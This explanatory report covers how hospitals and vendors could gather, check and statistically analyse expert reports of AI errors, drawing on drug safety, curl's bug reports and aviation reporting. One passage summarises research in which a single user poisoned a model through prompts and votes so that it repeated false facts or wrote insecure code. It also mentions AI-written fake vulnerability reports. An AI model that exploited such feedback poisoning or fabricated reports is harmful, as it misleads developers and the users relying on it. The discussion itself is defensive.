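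Harm that actually occurred should be recorded separately, and the causality scales used in drug safety can help with this. The reporter's severity grade should stay in the record but not determine the final grade. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of the reports curl has received in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity, and that reporters almost never understate a problem. For years, curl also paid more for severe flaws, which gave reporters a reason to exaggerate. Doctors don't have that incentive, so their grades may be more accurate.

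### Finding the cause

The investigator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

**The user.** The recording shows whether the doctor dictated the schedule while the scribe was listening, and the settings show whether she had chosen a very short note style.

**Retrieved documents.** Some products look up documents before answering. If a legal memo relies on an overruled case, the investigator should check which documents the product found. The decision that overruled the case may be missing from the product's database. If adding that decision fixes the memo, the database or the search probably caused the error.

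**Product settings.** The vendor can run the same transcript with a different template, length limit or set of instructions.

**The model.** If everything else stays the same and another model keeps the schedule, the original model probably contributed to the error.

Each comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. If the schedule disappears in 15 of 60 runs with the short template and one of 60 with the long one, the template almost certainly matters. If it disappears in one of five runs with one template and none of five with the other, the difference could easily be chance. Causes can also combine, as when a model drops dosing steps only under a tight length limit. The vendor has to run most of these tests, but the hospital can confirm the error and warn its doctors before anyone knows the cause.

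### Mistaken and hostile reports

Most bad reports are probably honest mistakes. Even at curl, where many reporters are security researchers, most reports don't describe a real vulnerability. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a human acknowledges each report, and the team explains any rejection. This takes time, but it gives the reporter a chance to supply evidence that the team missed.

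Coordinated campaigns are harder to document. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that hostile feedback could teach a model to favour certain political bodies or unscientific views, but its evidence comes from experiments with an existing dataset, not from a real campaign. In a reporting scheme, opponents of a vaccine might send 200 complaints about a chatbot's correct advice. All 200 would fail the same check, so the campaign would look like a serious fault only if the administrator counted complaints instead of confirmed errors.

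A sudden burst of similar reports can result from a coordinated campaign or a bad update, so the administrator should check whether the reports come from separate sessions and contain separate outputs. Confirming that each reporter is a doctor also helps, but it may deter doctors who fear their employers from reporting.

A third danger arises when developers train models on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could make a model repeat false facts or write insecure code. A few hundred interactions could be enough, and the model's scores on general tests barely changed. But the models were small, and in the main experiments one training example in ten was hostile, a share that one user among millions could hardly reach. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025)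 describes an earlier attack on this kind of training that may have needed an impractical amount of hostile data. The threat to today's large products is therefore plausible but unproven.

Users can also give harmful feedback without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case in which a user praised a chatbot for an answer that broke its safety rules.

Developers can guard against false reports by using an expert's report as a test case first and training on it only after somebody has confirmed the error, though this delays honest corrections. Limiting how much any one account can influence training takes less work, but it would also limit a careful specialist who reports often.

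### How AI-written reports flooded curl

The curl project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a security flaw, depending on its severity. In May 2025 it received a convincing report of a flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a web protocol, with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. But the supposedly flawed function didn't exist, and the debugging session was fake, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it. He estimated that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 by early 2026.

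He tried several defences. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project ended its bounty.

The false reports mostly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports had recently arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that practically no invented reports remained by October, although AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds that had arrived in recent months. Better AI tools explain both the higher quality and the higher volume. Ending payments probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement,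 because the number of reports should then have fallen.

Accurate reports are harder to deal with, because the team can't dismiss them. In September 2025, curl received three or four a week. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) records about ten a day over several days in October 2026. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. Attackers can now read about those flaws before curl fixes them, so the project keeps reports of severe flaws private.

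On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project a single email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities, from a scan the project had requested. Anthropic rated one of them medium and the rest low. Each came with a way to trigger the problem, and many had a suggested repair (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). A hospital that has a model read every note could also give itself a large number of reports to check, since the searches in the scribe audit proposed about 24 candidate errors per note.

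### What the defences cost honest reporters

According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, that every way of limiting reports makes it harder for everyone to submit them. That burden would be different for doctors and lawyers than for security researchers.

| Defence | What it helps against | Cost to honest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Require the original output or session number | Invented and mistaken reports | Excludes people who didn't keep the output or can't share it |
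| Confirm the reporter's profession | Fake accounts and campaigns | Deters people who need to stay anonymous |
| Limit open reports per person | Floods from one source | Blocks the most diligent reporters |
| Ban AI-written reports | Very little, because people stop admitting it | Penalises those who are truthful or need help with the language |
| Charge a deposit | Careless mass reporting | Few doctors would pay to help a vendor |
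| Let a model reject weak reports | High volume | A strict instruction can reject genuine errors |
| Ask for a short summary in the reporter's own words | Long, padded reports | A minute or two of writing |

A hospital's internal channel needs few of these defences. Its doctors have already logged in, and the product can attach the original draft, so inventing an error is difficult and pointless. An open public form needs more defences, and could start with the evidence and the short summary, using a model to sort reports but not to reject any. If the volume is still too high, a limit could apply only to people who have never had a report confirmed. A limit of two open reports for everyone could have kept the most prolific physician in the University of California study from submitting reports for much of the trial.

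## Finding patterns across reports

A reviewer who has confirmed nine dose errors in a month still doesn't know whether a single fault in the scribe caused them all, or whether nine is unusual. Somebody has to group reports of the same error, compare their number with what is normal, and decide when the difference justifies an investigation.

### Grouping reports by meaning

Three doctors may describe the same missing steroid taper schedule as "taper missing", "no step-down for the pred" and "didn't say how to come off steroids". A search for "taper" finds only the first. Software that turns text into lists of numbers, like the program that sorted the University of California scribe comments, would probably place all three close together because they have similar meanings.

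Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built an early tool of this kind, Deblinder. They trained a model to tell whether the person in a photograph was wearing glasses, then paid online workers to look at photographs the model had got wrong and write a sentence about why it might have failed. Deblinder picked out key phrases from the 163 reports and arranged them on a map, with related words such as "frames" and "rims" near each other and frequent phrases in larger type. A developer could click on a phrase to read the reports it came from.

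Ten practitioners, eight of them PhD students, tried the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Seven suggested that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. Their agreement shows that the map made common complaints easy to find, but all ten saw the same reports, so it isn't evidence that the complaints were right.

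Cabrera and colleagues point out that the reports described only failures, so the model might have handled most clear-rimmed glasses correctly. The workers could also have been wrong about the cause, for example if the people with clear rims were also wearing their glasses low on the nose. Deblinder therefore let developers collect new photographs of people in clear-rimmed glasses and count the model's mistakes, or darken the rims in one photograph and see whether the model's answer changed. A scribe's vendor could run the same checks by dictating 20 new tapering schedules, or by changing only the drug in a dictation that had failed.

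The researchers also tested whether the suspected weaknesses were real. They added 673 photographs to the training data, many of them showing clear-rimmed glasses or covered faces, and compared the result with that of adding 644 ordinary photographs. The chosen photographs helped more at almost every size of training set, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. The reports had evidently identified real weaknesses. But the workers were paid to explain failures that the researchers had already found, so the study can't show which failures users would notice and report on their own.

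Three of the practitioners were unsure how specific to be. One couldn't decide between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". Similarly, a missing prednisone schedule could count as a medication error, a missing dose or a missing tapering step. Broad groups fill up quickly, but an engineer learns little from them, while a narrow group may never contain enough reports to attract attention. The administrator can avoid the choice by putting narrow groups inside broad ones and counting the reports in each.

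### Letting a language model sort the reports

A language model can read a whole report instead of matching key phrases. In the r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues had a model judge three times whether each post belonged to a topic and took the majority answer.

A simple count of the forum's 5,568 requests for help would have mixed beginners' questions with possible faults. Splitting the requests into subgroups showed that, between January 2023 and November 2025, the share asking for guidance or how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share reporting that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. However, 26% of the requests fitted none of the subgroups. In an error-reporting scheme, somebody should read these leftovers regularly, because a new kind of error is likely to appear there first.

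Topics that seem similar can also differ in how often they involve a particular complaint. Of the 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, only 364 were also about emotional attachment to it. About 6.6% of the posts about attachment alone included a complaint about a recent drop in quality, compared with 1.0% of those about therapy alone. Merging the two topics would have hidden this difference.

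Categories go out of date as well. Dai and colleagues designed their monitor to check how well its existing topics described new posts and to learn a new set when the fit became too poor. It did so three times between March 2023 and November 2025. One update replaced a topic about Google Bard with one about its successor, Gemini. A reporting scheme that adds a category in April should also sort its earlier reports again, or the error it describes will seem to have started in April.

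### Comparing one version with the others

Disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of error makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product or version. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Dose errors | Other errors | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 24 (a) | 176 (b) | 200 |
| All other versions | 60 (c) | 1,740 (d) | 1,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

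PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 12% ÷ 3.33% = 3.6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (24 × 1,740) / (176 × 60) = 3.95

A ratio of 1 would mean that dose errors were no more prominent among version B's reports than among the others. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst calculates a 95% interval for the ROR:

ROR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

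This gives about 2.4 to 6.5. Since the whole interval lies above 1, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing version B with the whole collection also shows the excess. Dose errors make up 84 of the 2,000 reports, so version B's 200 reports would be expected to include about 8.4 of them, but they include 24. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the expected count, about 1.5 here, is called the information component, and zero means no excess.

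*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds in drug safety. One common rule requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a score of at least 4 on the chi-square test. The European Medicines Agency asks for at least five reports, according to *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs* (2024). Version B easily meets all of these thresholds.

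Suppose one clinician sent 15 of the 24 dose-error reports. Without those 15, version B has nine dose errors among 185 reports. The PRR and the ROR both fall to about 1.5, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.0. Because the interval includes 1, version B no longer triggers the alarm.

The formula had treated the 15 reports as independent evidence, although they all depended on one person's patients, dictation and reporting habits. A single sleep specialist seems to have distorted the topics in the University of California study in much the same way. But the clinician may be right, since she may prescribe more drugs than her colleagues or check her notes more carefully. The administrator should phone her and ask a few colleagues to check their notes. Every published ratio should come with the number of separate reporters and a second ratio recalculated without the most frequent reporter.

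### What the ratios can't show

Version B can have a high ratio without making more dose errors. Suppose version B drafted a million notes and the other versions 600,000. Version B then has 24 dose-error reports per million notes and the others have 100. Its PRR is still 3.6, because reports about everything else fell even further, from 2,900 per million notes to 176. A vendor that fixed most other faults and made some progress on doses could therefore trigger an alarm about doses.

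The opposite mistake, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. If version B made every kind of error five times as often, and doctors reported each kind as readily as before, dose errors would make up the same share of reports and the PRR would stay at 1, even though the product had become much worse.

Drug researchers often misuse these ratios. Cutroneo and colleagues describe published studies that use them to claim that a drug caused a reaction, estimate how common the reaction is, or rank drugs by safety. Critics call this "pharmacovigilance syndrome". According to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2025), the ratios can't measure risk mainly because the denominator, the number of people exposed to the drug, is missing.

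AI vendors usually know how many notes each version drafted. If they share those counts, the administrator can calculate reports per note and should look at that figure first. The ratio is most useful to an outside body that has the reports but not the counts.

### Publicity and dominant complaints

Suppose a newspaper reports that version B gets doses wrong, and 20 doctors then remember similar errors and report them. Version B now has 44 dose errors among 220 reports, and its PRR jumps from 3.6 to 6.0 even though the scribe hasn't changed. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias.

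The 20 reports don't show that the error has become more common, although all of them may be true and any of them could give the vendor a useful test case. The administrator should record the date of the story and calculate the ratio from reports that arrived before it. New versions also attract attention because they are new, so it is fairer to compare version B's first month with the first months of earlier versions.

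One very common complaint can hide a real signal. If version B also moved the save button and 300 doctors complained, its 24 dose errors would be among 500 reports instead of 200. The PRR would drop to 1.44, and the interval for the ROR would run from 0.9 to 2.4, so the alarm would disappear. Conversely, if a login failure added 1,800 reports about the other versions, version B's PRR would double to 7.2.

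In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years that Dai and colleagues studied. If people had posted about some specialist error five times a day throughout, that error's share of posts would have fallen from 4% to 0.7%.

Administrators can reduce the problem by removing complaints about layout, speed and logins before calculating anything. They should also watch the raw number of reports about each serious error, which doesn't depend on complaints about other things.

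### Testing reports as they arrive

The ratio describes a collection of reports at one moment. If an administrator recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every new report, each recalculation adds another chance of a false alarm. If the reports keep coming, a false alarm will almost certainly occur eventually.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that allows constant checking. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. Groups can be defined by age, medical specialty or anything else the reports record.

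Suppose rheumatologists draft 10% of a hospital's notes with an AI scribe. The administrator chooses a level of over-representation, say 1.75, and tests whether they send more than 17.5% of the reports. The program bets in the same way as PuLSE, the forum monitor, but it multiplies its stake after each report instead of each day, by

1 + λ(x − 0.175)

Here x is 1 if the report came from a rheumatologist and 0 if it didn't, and λ is again the size of the bet. If rheumatologists' true share of the reports is 17.5% or less, the chance that the stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. A hospital that tests 20 specialties this way therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them.

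This protection makes the test slower. If rheumatologists actually send 30% of the reports, the stake takes about 113 reports to reach 200 even with the best possible bets, or nearly four months at 30 reports a month. If rheumatology were the only group tested, the stake would have to reach only 10 for the same protection, which would take about 50 reports. A small hospital should therefore test only the few groups it has reason to worry about.

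### From over-reporting to higher risk

Rheumatologists may send more reports because the scribe works less well for them, or because they are quicker to complain. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the rate of reports divided by the rate of harmful events, which here are the scribe's harmful errors. The ratio counts mistaken reports too, so it isn't simply the share of harmful errors that doctors report.

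Write ρ for the ratio across all users and ρ_G for the ratio within the group G. Bayes' rule shows how over-representation depends on them:

share of reports ÷ share of use = P(report | G) ÷ P(report)

= [ρ_G × P(error | G)] ÷ [ρ × P(error)]

= (ρ_G ÷ ρ) × relative risk

The relative risk is how often the group meets an error, compared with the average for everyone. Dividing both sides by ρ_G ÷ ρ gives:

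relative risk = over-representation ÷ (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

If the over-representation is at least 1.75 and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, the relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4.

For example, suppose the scribe drafts 100,000 notes, 10,000 of them for rheumatologists. Harmful errors occur in 5,000 notes, and doctors send 400 reports, or 8 for every 100 errors. Rheumatologists send 70 of those reports, or 17.5%. If they send at most 10 reports for every 100 errors, at least 700 of their notes must contain harmful errors. That is at least 7% of their notes, compared with 5% overall.

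The calculation depends on the limit of 1.25, which the administrator has to assume. The reports alone can't show whether it is right.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis after covid vaccination, in the order they arrived in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. At an over-representation threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before US regulators opened vaccination to children aged 12 to 15. At the stricter threshold of 3, it flagged the same two groups after 80 and 302 reports. A less cautious test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February.

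This result is encouraging because published studies took much longer to reach the same finding. But the researchers chose myocarditis knowing it had turned out to matter, though they argue that doctors' early case studies would have given an administrator a reason to choose it too. They also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated, by multiplying the share for each age band by the share for men. And young men are more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine, so the test could identify them as a group to investigate but couldn't show that the vaccine was the cause.

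The second test used real mortgage decisions from 2019 at three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had reported these decisions, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports for about 183,000 refused applicants in 115 groups by race, sex and age. They varied who was likely to complain and ran each simulation 100 times. The table gives the betting test's average results. The researchers could calculate the true relative risk of the first group flagged because they had the full data.

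| Who reports | Threshold 1.2: reports needed | True relative risk | Threshold 1.8: reports needed | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (one run never finished) | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the flagged groups did have a higher risk, even when most reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average relative risk only modestly but required 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it if the alarm comes quickly, which their method allows without extra false alarms.

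The simulations also show how easily the assumption about reporting can fail. Even when mostly the right people complained, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 1.4 times the average, above the 1.25 in the example. In the other two cases, the highest ratios were 2.3 and 2.7 times the average. With a threshold of 1.8 and a limit of 2.7, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The good results in the table therefore depended partly on this dataset. In one simulation with misleading reports, the less cautious test flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

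### When the assumptions fail for AI users

Doctors' reporting habits can differ by far more than 25%. In the University of California study, one of 470 physicians wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Suppose that physician's specialty had ten members and the other nine wrote nothing. The specialty would make up 2% of the physicians but send 32% of the comments, so it would be over-represented by a factor of about 15 even if the scribe made no more errors there than elsewhere. Counting each doctor once for each type of error would remove most of this effect, but it would also discard evidence that the error recurred.

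The test also requires each group's share of use. A hospital can look up how many notes each specialty drafts, but a chatbot company may not know which of its users are lawyers, and an outside body may not have usage figures for either product. The shares also change. If a large rheumatology clinic starts using the scribe in June, the rheumatologists' share of reports should rise even if nothing has gone wrong. The administrator can update the expected share every month.

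If an AI product changes during a test, the result mixes the old version with the new one. The r/ChatGPT monitor lets its operator restart the tests when OpenAI releases a model. A hospital can do the same after an update if the vendor announces it. The hospital can also treat each version as a group, much as Dai and colleagues suggest testing for a faulty batch of medicine. If version B drafted 30% of the notes but accounted for 55% of the dose-error reports, the hospital would have reason to examine that version more closely.

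Reports may also influence one another. If somebody mentions missing doses at a department meeting, ten colleagues may report old cases that afternoon. The betting test would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The administrator should count such a burst as one report, or leave it out of the test and investigate it separately.

Comparing groups can't reveal an error that affects every group equally. If a scribe starts leaving one dose in 50 out of the notes for every specialty, each specialty's share of the reports stays the same. The administrator would have to notice the error from the rise in reports per note.

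### When a pattern should trigger an investigation

A hospital with an AI scribe could combine the earlier rule of five confirmed reports in 30 days with others, all written before the reports arrive:

| What the administrator sees | What happens next |
|---|---|
| One confirmed critical error, such as ten times the correct insulin dose | Investigate the same day |
| Five confirmed reports of one error within 30 days, from at least three doctors | Warn all doctors and send the vendor a formal request |
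| At least five reports and an ROR interval entirely above 1, with and without the most frequent reporter | A pharmacist reads the reports within a week |
| The sequential test flags a specialty or version | A pharmacist reads the reports and checks the share of use, recent updates and publicity |

The first rule uses no statistics because a hospital shouldn't wait for a second patient to receive a tenfold overdose. The numbers in the other rules are starting points, and the hospital should adjust them after seeing how many alarms are real.

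Cutroneo and colleagues call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a signal that people have checked. Drug safety staff then check whether the reaction is already known and whether the cases are similar. The hospital's pharmacist can likewise check whether the problem is on the vendor's list of known failures and whether the 24 "dose errors" describe the same problem. If half involve missing units and half involve misheard numbers, the vendor may have two faults to fix.

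Most alarms will be false. Suppose the administrator makes 400 comparisons, covering 40 types of error across ten versions. Even if no version differs from the rest, a rule that requires only the 95% interval to lie above 1 will raise about ten false alarms. Investigating all ten fully, at six hours each, would take the hospital 60 hours. A 20-minute first look at each would take less than three and a half hours in total and might be enough to rule out eight of them. Requiring at least five reports from several reporters before raising an alarm would also reduce the number of false alarms.

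Drug regulators accept many false alarms. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, according to a summary by NIHS, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences. The agency's safety committee assessed 71 confirmed signals that year, 39 validated by the agency and 32 by EU member states. The agency therefore validated about one in 32 of the signals it reviewed. Of the 71 confirmed signals, 32 led to changes in the product information and 14 to a recommendation to continue routine monitoring. A regulator can tolerate this many false alarms because it has specialist staff and some of the signals concern dangerous reactions, but a hospital with one part-time pharmacist can't.

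False alarms also use up attention, and doctors who receive several may ignore the next warning. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that poorly reported and misread analyses cause unjustified alarm and obscure true signals. They promote a guideline, READUS-PV, for reporting these analyses more carefully. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) responds that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives.

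The right threshold therefore depends on how serious the error is. If one alarm in ten is real and each takes six hours to investigate, the hospital spends 60 hours for every fault it finds. Spending that long is reasonable to find a scribe that gets insulin doses wrong, but not to find one that misspells clinic names.

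## Getting experts to report

If doctors report one in 50 AI errors and a hospital waits for five reports before warning them, about 250 errors will occur before the warning. The administrator should therefore find out roughly how many errors go unreported, and why, before choosing a remedy.

### How much goes unreported in drug safety

Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious reactions.

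A newer estimate is almost the same. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (2022), Rey, Gras and colleagues studied kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital in the first half of 2019. Only 6.1% reached the national database, although French health professionals have a duty to report drug reactions. Doctors were more likely to report severe cases. Of the patients in the database, 27.8% had needed dialysis, compared with 6.9% of those whose injuries went unreported.

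Some events are reported much more often. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an Australian hospital that had reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, although in a Canadian study only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme. In aviation, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people report 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike can leave a dent that pilots, mechanics and airport staff may all see. But usually only one doctor sees that a tapering schedule is missing from a note, and once she adds it, the note no longer shows the error.

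### A rough figure for AI scribes

The University of California physicians wrote comments on 0.93% of their consultations, while Fox and colleagues verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the scribe notes they audited. If both figures described the same notes, and every comment concerned a real failure, the physicians would have commented on about 3% of the faulty notes.

That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The first study covered one product in live use, while the second ran recorded and scripted consultations through three products. Depending on the reviewer's standard, between 28% and 97% of notes counted as faulty, which alone moves the estimate from 3.3% to 1%. Some of the comments were also praise or complaints about layout.

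The audit also counted errors that a busy doctor might never have noticed, but under-reporting, strictly speaking, covers only errors that experts notice but don't report. Dai and colleagues couldn't tell which of the 415 physicians who reported nothing had corrected errors and which had overlooked them.

### Two better ways to estimate it

A hospital can get a much better figure by auditing a random sample of its own notes. Suppose its scribe drafts 20,000 notes a month. Clinicians compare a random 400 of these drafts with the recordings, by the same standard they apply to reports. They find errors in 60, or 15%, which implies about 3,000 faulty drafts that month (roughly 2,300 to 3,700, allowing for chance). If doctors' confirmed reports covered 90 different notes, they reported about 3% of the faulty ones.

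The clinicians should also look at the signed notes. If doctors had corrected 45 of the 60 faulty drafts, they had seen those errors, and an easier way to report might have captured more of them. The errors in the other 15 would have gone into the record, probably because nobody noticed them, and a feedback button doesn't help people report errors they haven't noticed.

An audit of this size takes about 67 hours at ten minutes a note, and it may contain only one or two tapering schedules. Capture-recapture is more practical for a specific, uncommon error. Ecologists invented it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A hospital can replace the two catches with two separate sources of identified errors.

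Suppose pharmacists check prescriptions against notes and find 60 notes with missing tapering steps in a year. Doctors report 20 such notes, including 12 that the pharmacists also found.

| | Doctors reported it | Doctors didn't report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists found it | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Pharmacists didn't find it | 8 | 32 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The pharmacists found 12 of the 20 notes that doctors reported, or 60%. If they found 60% of all the faulty notes, then their 60 notes are 60% of the total:

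total = (60 × 20) ÷ 12 = 100

So doctors reported about 20% of these errors, and about 32 notes escaped both groups. With numbers this small, the estimate is loose. A Belgian study, *Legionnaires’ disease*, used a correction called Chapman's estimator for that reason. Here it gives

(61 × 21) ÷ 13 − 1 = 97.5

with a 95% interval from about 69 to 126. The doctors' share could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 29%.

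Rey and colleagues calculated their French figure the same way. A review of patient records had found 445 drug-induced kidney injuries and the national database held 36, with 27 appearing in both. The estimated total was therefore 445 × 36 ÷ 27, or 593, and the 36 reports are 6.1% of that.

The method works only if the two sources are independent. Suppose six of the 12 shared notes reached the doctors' list because a pharmacist phoned and suggested a report. Without those calls, doctors would have reported 14 notes, six of them also on the pharmacists' list, and the estimate would have been 60 × 14 ÷ 6 = 140. The calls therefore made the problem look smaller. Severe errors have a similar effect, because both groups are more likely to catch them. For this reason, *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites advice to use at least three sources. A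 hospital's third source could be a language model that compares every transcript with its note.

Both lists must also use the same definition of the error, cover the same period and identify each note, so that somebody can match them. Rey and colleagues could match anonymised reports only because the regional drug-safety centre had kept the original records. If a scheme deletes every identifier to protect its reporters, its operators can't use this method to measure the errors it misses.

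### Why experts stay silent

For decades, researchers have asked health professionals why they don't report adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of this question from 36 countries. The last column of the table contains invented examples of how a doctor or lawyer might apply each reason to an AI error.

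| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it | What an AI user might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, where or how to report | 86.2% | 37.8% | "A dropped sentence isn't an incident" |
| Lack of time, energy or interest | 84.6% | 33.3% | "I can fix it faster than I can report it" |
| Belief that serious problems are already known | 46.2% | 28.6% | "The vendor must have noticed" |
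| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% | "Maybe I mumbled" |
| No form at hand | 33.8% | 37.4% | "Where is that link?" |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% | "I signed that note" |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% | "It's only one memo" |
| Wish for payment | 21.5% | 22.2% | "Why should I test their product for free?" |
| No reply to earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% | "I told them in March" |
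| Worries about confidentiality | 9.2% | 13.4% | "The client's contract is in that chat" |

The two percentages measure different things. Only six of the 65 studies found that lack of a reply was a reason for not reporting, but in those six it was about as common as lack of time was elsewhere. The surveys may also make people look more willing to report than they are, because none of the 65 studies adequately described those who didn't answer, and someone who ignores a survey about reporting probably ignores the reporting form too.

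Experts who say they have "no time" to report can mean several things. *Impact of multifaceted interventions on the knowledge, attitude, and practice*, a Vietnamese study, found that 98.8% of doctors blamed lack of time for not reporting, and the same share saw no benefit in reporting. After a campaign to encourage reporting, the share of participants citing lack of time halved. Their workload presumably hadn't halved, so the campaign either made reporting quicker or persuaded people that it was worth a few minutes.

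Other people don't think they have anything to report. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 78% of the health professionals who had never reported a reaction said they would have if they had become aware of one. Among those who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always reported reactions. Reporting once may make people more aware of the reactions they don't report. Many of the scribe users who don't report errors may likewise see adding a missing dose as ordinary editing, and the hospital could show them examples of the corrections it wants reported.

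When experts get no response to their reports, the quality of the reports can fall before the number does. *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions* describes interviews with Ugandan health workers about dolutegravir, an HIV drug. One had reported many patients' loss of libido to the drug authority, saw no effect, and said, "After a while we quit reporting." Others kept reporting but left out details because they believed nobody used the reports.

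Even people who look for AI flaws professionally often don't know how to report them, and a rheumatologist is unlikely to know more. Many of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, whether the flaw would become public and which other organisations would see it.

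Experts may fear that reporting an AI error will expose their own misconduct. This fear is mostly absent from drug reporting, because a doctor who prescribes an approved drug has done nothing wrong if the patient reacts badly. But a lawyer who reports that a chatbot invented a case may be admitting that she used it without permission, pasted in a client's document or failed to check the citation. Courts already fine lawyers for failing to check citations. She may also be deterred because her firm's contract with the vendor restricts what staff may say about the product, or because she doesn't know whether it does.

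### What aviation gives pilots in return

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap.

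The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, offers them a limited immunity if they report to NASA, which can't. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule can still have the violation on her record, but the agency won't fine her or suspend her certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
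- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

The proof is the strip of the report form with her name on it. NASA stamps it with the date the report arrives. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone her to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip to her and keeps no copy. Analysts remove everything that could identify her and eventually destroy the original report, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes. If the FAA later learns of the violation from radar, she can produce the strip, but the FAA can't get her account of the event from NASA. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

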